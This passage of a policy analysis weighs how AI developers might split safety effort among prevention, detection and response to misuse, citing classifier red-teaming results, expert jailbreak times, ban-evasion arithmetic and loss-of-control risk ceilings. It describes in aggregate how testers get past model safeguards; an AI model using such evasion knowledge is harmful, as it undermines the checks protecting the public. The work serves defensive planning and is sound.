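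The estimates are also dated. They include a hypothetical future AI that can do every task in two sets of hacking tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score on one set at about 93% by July 2026, although scores on the other were still low.

Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through an interface, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. For a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that the multiplier would have to be about 0.015 to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year in added harm with public access. The inputs are their own guesses, scaled to a rough estimate of $500 billion for yearly global cybercrime losses. They do not claim that any existing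 vetting scheme reaches 0.015. These figures are less useful than their list of what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often vetting lets the wrong person in and how often accounts get stolen.

### Does filtering last?

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence on how long the effects of data filtering last. It trained language models of about 7 billion parameters with and without text on biological threats, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly 200 million words) of relevant text. The filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities.

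A well-equipped group could probably go further than 300 million tokens. Someone with a home computer and no collection of specialist text would struggle, and there are many more people like that. The experiment is limited because its models are far smaller than the leading ones and its tests measured knowledge instead of the ability to build anything.

Nor does it give a value for a, which depends on where else misusers can go. Suppose that models with a safeguard account for a share s of the misuse, and that a share f of the people they turn away find another model. Then roughly

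a = s·(1 − f)

If developers had safeguarded a family as dominant as Wan 2.x, and half of its misusers had gone elsewhere, a would be 0.94 × 0.5, or 0.47. For a developer with a tenth of the misuse, nine tenths of which moves on, a is 0.01. The same filter could therefore be an excellent use of effort or nearly worthless, and laboratory tests of the filter can't show which. Planners also need to know f, and measuring it requires tracking what misusers do after a filter blocks them.

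### How much misuse do classifiers stop?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports the results of 10,000 automated attempts to get forbidden answers from one of the company's models. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of a simpler design.

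The first system stopped an extra 81.6% of attacks and an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which gives it a Targetedness Ratio of about 215 in Anderljung and Hazell's formula. With the Value Ratio of 0.2 from the earlier example, the harm it averts is 43 times the value it destroys, before counting the cost of computing. Very few safety measures would look that good, but the 81.6% comes from automated attacks, which are not a sample of real misuse.

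In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its human experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. But they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Whether seven hours is a lot depends on who is trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could turn such times into an estimate of risk:

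1. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain in a given time.
2. A second team finds out how long it takes to get back in after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's total for every ban they would have received.
3. The developer compares the result with how long would-be misusers are prepared to spend.

The developer in their paper is hypothetical, but a simple example illustrates the third step. Suppose the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed. If the average is one hour, a ten-minute barrier stops 15% of them and a seven-hour barrier stops 99.9%. If the average is 100 hours, the seven-hour barrier stops only 7%. Improvements on this scale could therefore nearly end casual misuse of a hosted model while barely affecting determined groups.

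None of these figures applies to private copies of open-weight models, so b is at most the classifier's success rate multiplied by the share of misuse that passes through monitored systems, plus whatever harm monitoring of the outside world prevents. Companies can measure the success rate, but the share seems to be unknown for every kind of misuse.

### What happened after a law and a closure?

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such material, shut down after losing a key service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened next on the forum 4chan and two other, unnamed sites.

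To estimate how much activity there would have been without the law and the closure, they compared each site's deepfake section with a weighted mix of sections with other sexual content. They chose the mix so that its activity closely followed the deepfake section's before the end of April. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the two after that.

| Site and section | Change in posts per week | Did it stand out from the comparison sections? |
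|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Yes, but with few sections to compare |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends. The number of new contributors also rose on both unnamed sites.

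The result is strong evidence that the two events did not cause a collapse in this activity, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. On Site A the increase began in March, before the House vote, perhaps because of new British rules. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April and was still recovering. AI image tools also kept improving that year, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the others.

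The study also provides little evidence about g, the rate at which response removes harm. The researchers saw no sign that the three sites were taking anything down, and their data end in September 2025, eight months before US regulators began to enforce the 48-hour removal rule. So they observed the effect of a threat and a closure. A similar study of the period after May 2026 would be much more useful for setting g.

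Evidence on banning accounts is thinner still. AI companies describe individual cases and sometimes publish totals, but they seldom say how long an abusive account lasted. That matters because banned users come back. Someone who lasts three days before each ban and needs three days to open a new account is shut out half of the time. If the company bans each account after one day instead, the person is shut out 75% of the time. Increasing the time needed to return from three days to nine has the same effect.

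### Claude Mythos Preview

One recent case involved all three levers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

The concern had some basis. The UK institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, completed it in two of ten, and no earlier model had finished it. The simulation has no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but was less sure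 that it was better at finding them.

As a preventive measure, the restriction delayed misusers' access to the capability somewhat. When the institute tested open-weight models that summer, around four months after the announcement, none of them had caught up. The best one did about as well on the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which had failed in all 15 attempts. But GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and a misuser who could get past its safeguards had part of the capability within weeks.

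Defenders then had to use the time to find flaws and then fix them, and the fixing has gone slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

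That percentage may make the situation look worse than it is, because some of the reports were presumably recent and some flaws matter far more than others. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to the French technology site Clubic. If a similar share applied here, attackers would exploit about 70 of the 5,083, and maintainers who could guess which ones might already have dealt with most of the danger. Still, with a backlog this large, finding more flaws adds little until somebody has time to repair them, so the next dollar should probably go to maintainers.

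Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open-weight model can exploit the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Delivering updates faster is therefore part of response, and it becomes more valuable as open models improve. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of serious disclosures in October 2026 that already strained the emergency teams that do this work, although Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working.

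On 9 June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so the company now relies less on prevention and much more on detection. Legitimate users whose requests are passed on still get an answer, so the company can use a more sensitive classifier than if it refused those requests. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests still reach the stronger model to judge whether June was too early. They can see that the model went on sale long before maintainers had worked through the reported flaws, which means that most of the head start, in Commey's terms, had gone unused.

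### Best estimates, and the gaps that matter

| Parameter | Best estimate | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time until open-weight models catch up | 3–4 months in general, 4–7 months for hacking | Good for test scores, weak for real misuse |
| Speed of spread, β | No direct estimate; one collection of deepfake models grew about 7.5% a month in late 2024 | Weak, because it counts models and not people |
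| New harm from access, η | Higher with AI in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack | Weak; mostly simulated expert opinion |
| Effect of prevention, a | Unknown; filtering one model can survive 300 million tokens of retraining | Good for small models, none for all models together |
| Effect of detection, b | Up to about 95% on one hosted model, near zero on private copies unless traces appear elsewhere | Fair for hosted models, none overall |
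| Cost of detection to users | 0.05% to 0.4% of ordinary requests refused | Fair, but from one developer |
| Removal without response, δ | Unknown | None |
| Effect of response, g | Unknown; a new law and a site closure did not reduce deepfake activity elsewhere | Fair on displacement, none on removal |
| Repair of reported software flaws | About 4% recorded as fixed by November 2026 | Fair; one ledger that mixes minor and serious flaws |

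A planner who starts with C at 0.1 can choose between prevention and detection without knowing a precisely. With a distant horizon and later effort going to response, prevention is better as long as a is greater than b/9, which is 0.056 with the benchmark's b and would be 0.11 if detection were perfect. But how long prevention should last depends on a. It was 3.3 years with a at 0.6 and less than a year with a at 0.16. Tracking where misusers go after losing access to a model would narrow that range more than another laboratory test of filtering.

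The later part of the plan could be wrong if enough misuse passes through monitored systems. Once every would-be misuser has the capability, putting all effort into response leaves a harm stock of η/(δ + g), which is 1 with the example values. Putting it all into detection leaves η(1 − b)/δ, or 5(1 − b), so detection is better if it blocks more than 80% of misuse (b > 0.8). A classifier that stops 95.6% of the attempts it screens reaches that level if at least 84% of misuse passes through it. That much might pass through hosted chatbots and image services for some kinds of fraud or harassment, but this seems very unlikely for sexual deepfakes, which people can make at home.

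The answer also depends on whether removed material stays down. If reposting halves g to 0.4, detection needs a b of only 0.67, so 70% of misuse would have to pass through the classifier. Platforms could easily check this by searching for a random sample of removed images a month after taking them down.

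## Are fixed shares and trigger rules good enough?

Organisations usually promise a fixed share of their resources to safety, or adopt a policy that requires more safeguards once a model passes some test. They rarely solve an optimal-control problem to set a budget. Fixed shares and trigger rules are easier to explain and check than a plan that changes every month, so they are worth having if they work nearly as well.

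### Fixed shares

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a fixed share can fail, although it worked on loss of control rather than misuse. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the team, which would work on controlling AI more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never got close to 20%. The team depended on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, puts the share it received at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

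One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Waiting until the fourth year would be a poor plan if early research protects against more of the danger, as in Gan's model.

The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total after one year and 0.08% after four.

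Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for a larger share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets, to go to safety and ethical use. How much computing power safety needs to reach a third depends on where the extra power comes from. Gan's lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research and 5% in safety. If the extra power comes from capability research, safety reaches a third of the research total at 18% of all computing power. If it comes from serving customers, safety has to reach 25%.

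Checking either promise would be hard. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6% of its research computing. That estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. The company plans its computing power as one pool and does not assess it by individual workload.

These promises set the size of the safety budget, B. Organisations can also fix how they divide B among prevention, detection and response, but in the benchmark a fixed split raises the cost. In the ten-year example, the cost is 5.8 under the best plan and 6.8 under the best fixed split, which puts everything into response. Dividing the budget equally between prevention and response raises the cost to 8.7, because the prevention half achieves little in later years and the response half achieves little in early ones.

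### Choosing a share without knowing what works

A planner who has to commit to a fixed share may not know how well safety work will turn out. One way to choose the share is minimax regret. A share's regret is how much worse its result is than the best result the planner could have achieved by knowing in advance how well the work would turn out. The planner works out each share's largest possible regret and picks the share for which it is smallest.

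Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its data filters will work, and expects these losses:

| Rule | Loss if filters work | Loss if filters fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly prevention | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Mostly response | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The mixed rule is never the best of the three, but its regret is at most 2, so the developer should choose it. Choosing a rule by its maximum regret doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them.

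Gan applies the method to loss of control. A regulator must fix the shares for capability research, safety and customers before learning which of 13 possible safety technologies is real. In some, safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, or half of its knowledge becomes useless as models improve. The rule must keep customers' losses and development delays within set limits under all 13.

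In the ten technologies where safety work does not speed up capability research, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best fixed shares for that technology would. The difference is small because the risk under each rule varies across these technologies, but the best rule stays nearly the same.

The other three technologies have spillover, meaning that each unit of safety work also does a fifth of a unit of capability research. Better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator that knew there was spillover could require more safety work within the same limits. A regulator that didn't know can't risk it, because without spillover the extra work would push customers' losses over the limit. The largest regret is then 5.9 points in the main case and ranges from 4.9 to 8.4, depending on the limit on customers'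 losses and on whether customers can use the computing power freed when development ends. Finding out whether there is spillover would eliminate that regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

Some work against misuse probably has spillover too. Training a model to find software flaws for defenders may also make it better at attacking. A developer choosing a fixed share for such work should therefore find out early what other effects it has.

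Low regret doesn't mean low risk, however. In one of the technologies without spillover, danger continues after development ends, and the rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Gan also compares the chosen rule only with other fixed shares. When there is no spillover, letting the shares change over time reduces the risk much more than knowing the technology would:

| Rule, with customers paying for extra safety | Probability of catastrophe |
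|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 52.1% |
| Up to five changes | 51.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | 51.0% |

A rule with one well-chosen switch can be nearly as good as a detailed schedule, capturing 83% of the improvement. Safety gets 25.8% of computing power until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, and the 5% minimum after that. If the switch comes at the halfway point instead, with the best shares for that date, the risk is only 1.5 points higher.

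### Capability thresholds

Many safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, contain switches of this kind, which add safeguards when a model crosses a set level of capability. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, from Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, sets red lines that mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines that serve as early warnings and call for stronger safety and security measures. The lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

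Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI have adapted these lines for models that anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that pre-release tests should trigger action at a lower level of capability for such models. Developers can't recall the weights or monitor how people use them, so they need a larger margin of safety.

Like a bang-bang plan, a capability threshold turns a small change in a measurement into a large change in effort. But a bang-bang plan moves a fixed budget from one lever to another, while a capability threshold usually adds safeguards without cutting anything else. That works if the organisation can hire more people or buy more computing power when a model crosses the threshold. If it can't, staff have to drop other work, and unless the rule specifies which work, whoever is under the most pressure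 will choose.

The two also depend on different measurements. In the benchmark, the choice between prevention and response depends on how many would-be misusers have the capability and how much harm has accumulated, and a test of a new model measures neither. A very capable model may add little harm if misusers already have an equivalent, while a mediocre one may do a lot of damage if it is the first that runs on a home computer. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Capability is only one influence on these. Tse and colleagues partly deal with this by also considering where people use the model, who might misuse it, and how resilient society is.

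Capability thresholds make more sense for prevention, because a developer has to decide whether to withhold a model before there is any harm to measure. Response needs a trigger based on incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) suggests developing comprehensive emergency protocols. For misuse, such a protocol could move staff to takedown when, say, a random search finds twice as many abusive images as the month before. The search should be the same size each month, since reports can also rise because more people are looking.

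### What happens when the switch is late?

The benchmark shows how much worse the outcome is when the timing is wrong. Suppose a planner puts all safety effort into prevention until capability spread reaches a trigger level, then moves it all to response.

| Trigger level | Date of the switch | Total cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2.4 years | 5.89 |
| 30% | 3.4 years | 5.79 |
| 39% | 4.4 years | 5.91 |
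| 49% | 5.4 years | 6.29 |

Switching a year early or a year late raises the cost by only about 2%, because the two options are almost equally valuable around the best switching date. The increase grows disproportionately with larger errors. Switching two years late instead of one roughly quadruples it, to about 8%.

Starting prevention late is much worse. Suppose nobody recognises the danger for a year and that year's whole budget goes to response. Even if the planner then chooses the best length for the prevention phase, about a year and a half, the total cost is 6.47. Starting prevention on time would have saved 0.96 compared with response alone, and the late start loses about 70% of that. It adds almost six times as much to the total cost as ending prevention a year late, because prevention has its largest advantage over response at the beginning.

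Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*. They use an epidemic model to study how a government should use restrictions it can keep up for only a limited time. The aim is to keep the peak, the largest share of people infected at once, as low as possible. The modeled disease is like COVID-19, in that each case initially leads to three more and people are infectious for 14 days on average.

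The best plan has two phases. In the first, the government continually adjusts restrictions so that each case leads to exactly one more, which keeps the number of infected people constant while the number who can still catch the disease falls. In the second, it stops all transmission for the rest of the period. With 28 days of restrictions, this plan reduces the peak number of infected people from about 30% of the population to under 15%. No real government could control transmission so precisely, but a single level of restriction for the whole 28 days does almost as well if its strictness and starting date are right.

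However, if the government starts either plan a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no restrictions. Starting a week early is also harmful, but less so, because the larger wave then comes later and leaves time to prepare. The best start date falls during rapid growth, so a week's delay means facing a far larger outbreak. Early in this epidemic, infections multiply by about 2.7 a week.

Morris and colleagues recommend combining the short, strict measures with weak ones that last throughout the epidemic. Weak measures that cut transmission by 25% add little if the strict ones are perfectly timed, but they greatly reduce the damage if the strict ones start late. By the same arithmetic, the weak measures slow early growth from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold a week.

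The AI misuse benchmark is more forgiving because it counts all harm over ten years instead of the worst moment, and because its planner never has to stop. But some real opportunities for prevention are short. If open-weight models catch up after four months, and a developer spends two months testing a model after launch and another month restricting access, only one month of useful delay remains. Once a developer has published a model's weights, testing can no longer prevent misuse of that model.

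A trigger should therefore allow time for testing and preparation. Suppose the relevant capability doubles every four months, tests take two months, and safeguards take six months to build. The developer needs eight months' warning, so work should begin when capability is a quarter of the dangerous level. The yellow lines in Tse and colleagues' framework could provide this warning if developers set them far enough below the red ones. Basic filtering and monitoring on every model would serve as the weak, lasting measures, since they offer some protection when a test is late or wrong.

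### Limiting risk instead of effort

A regulator could instead limit the risk itself and let developers do whatever is needed to stay below that limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on loss of control, studies two promises a regulator might want to make together. The first is a ceiling on risk, set in the main scenario at about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe per month for three companies combined. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, in case a longer delay lets a rival overtake.

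Whether both promises can hold depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without any safety research, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety knowledge has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
2. If safety research is as productive as expected and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
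3. Development normally takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30.
4. Both promises are therefore impossible if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the expected level.

This calculation is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for development. Gan shows that 69% productivity is enough with a policy called learn-then-replay. The lab spends a year on safety research alone. By then its total computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. Gan does not settle whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 57% and 69%.

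Fixed shares keep development dates predictable but let the risk vary with how well safety research works, whereas a ceiling limits the risk but lets the dates vary. If a lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Fixed shares can even increase risk. One rule in the paper limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and gives safety 25%. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer before development ends.

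A ceiling can also prompt action too late. At full speed, Gan's lab passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and pausing after that can't undo the breach. If the lab learns first, it can stay below the ceiling with a delay of 7.5 months instead of 12, although customers give up more computing power early on.

The American rule that gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image resembles a ceiling, since it fixes a result and leaves platforms to find the staff. A ceiling can be met only with a large enough budget. In the benchmark, once every would-be misuser has the capability, the harm stock is 1 even if all effort goes into response. A regulator who promised to keep it at 0.5 would have to raise the budget or find better tools, because no division of the existing budget would be enough.

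### What would have to be true?

The effects of most safety measures are unknown, so a planner may find it easier to ask how large an effect would justify a measure. In an October 2025 report, the research institute RAND uses this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to explore when measures that prevent, mitigate or respond to AI risks are worth their cost.

Here is how such reasoning could work for misuse. Suppose a kind of misuse does $20 million of harm a year, spread evenly, and a company can spend $2 million on any of three measures:

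- A restriction on access works for four months, until misusers find a substitute. About $6.7 million of harm would occur in that time, so the restriction has to stop at least 30% of it.
- Monitoring works all year, so it has to stop at least 10% of the harm.
- A takedown team arrives after half of the damage from each case has happened. It has to prevent at least 20% of the rest.

The company can use these thresholds to decide which facts to look for, and often a rough estimate will be enough. If pilot tests suggest that monitoring stops between 30% and 60% of the harm, the company doesn't need a more precise figure to justify monitoring. But the thresholds don't rank the measures. The restriction has the highest threshold but might stop 90% of misuse while it lasts, which would make it the best use of money. The thresholds also don't give the best division of a limited budget, since detection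 and response may each be worthless without the other.

The thresholds also need regular revision. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people and organisations that weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the number who want the capability rises further above the number the rules allow. A restriction that was worth its cost with 100 would-be misusers may be too weak with 10,000, while monitoring that was too expensive for 100 may have become worthwhile.

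The same logic applies to a simple safeguard against bad timing, which is to keep a tenth of the budget on detection permanently. In the benchmark, this raises the total cost from 5.8 to about 6.1, because a planner who already sees everything gains little from detection. Without the safeguard, a real planner might notice the danger a year late, which would add about 0.7. The permanent team is therefore worth having if it has at least a 40% chance of preventing such a delay. A team half the size would add roughly half as much to the total, so if it gave the same warning, a 20% chance would be enough.

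### When is a simple rule good enough?

A fixed share is a reasonable way to protect the total safety budget from quarterly bargaining, provided that the promise states what it is a share of, when the money or computing power will arrive, and who can check. Fixed shares are a poor way to divide that budget among prevention, detection and response if their relative value changes a lot as the capability spreads. In that case, one planned change to the split recovers most of what a fixed split loses. The date of the change can be somewhat wrong if the capability spreads over years and the planner can still change course.

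Simple triggers lose much more when the opportunity is short or the decision is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights combines both problems, so a company has to set that trigger before release and at a cautious level. It can wait for better data before setting the trigger for moving staff from prevention to takedown, because it can move them back if it gets the date wrong.
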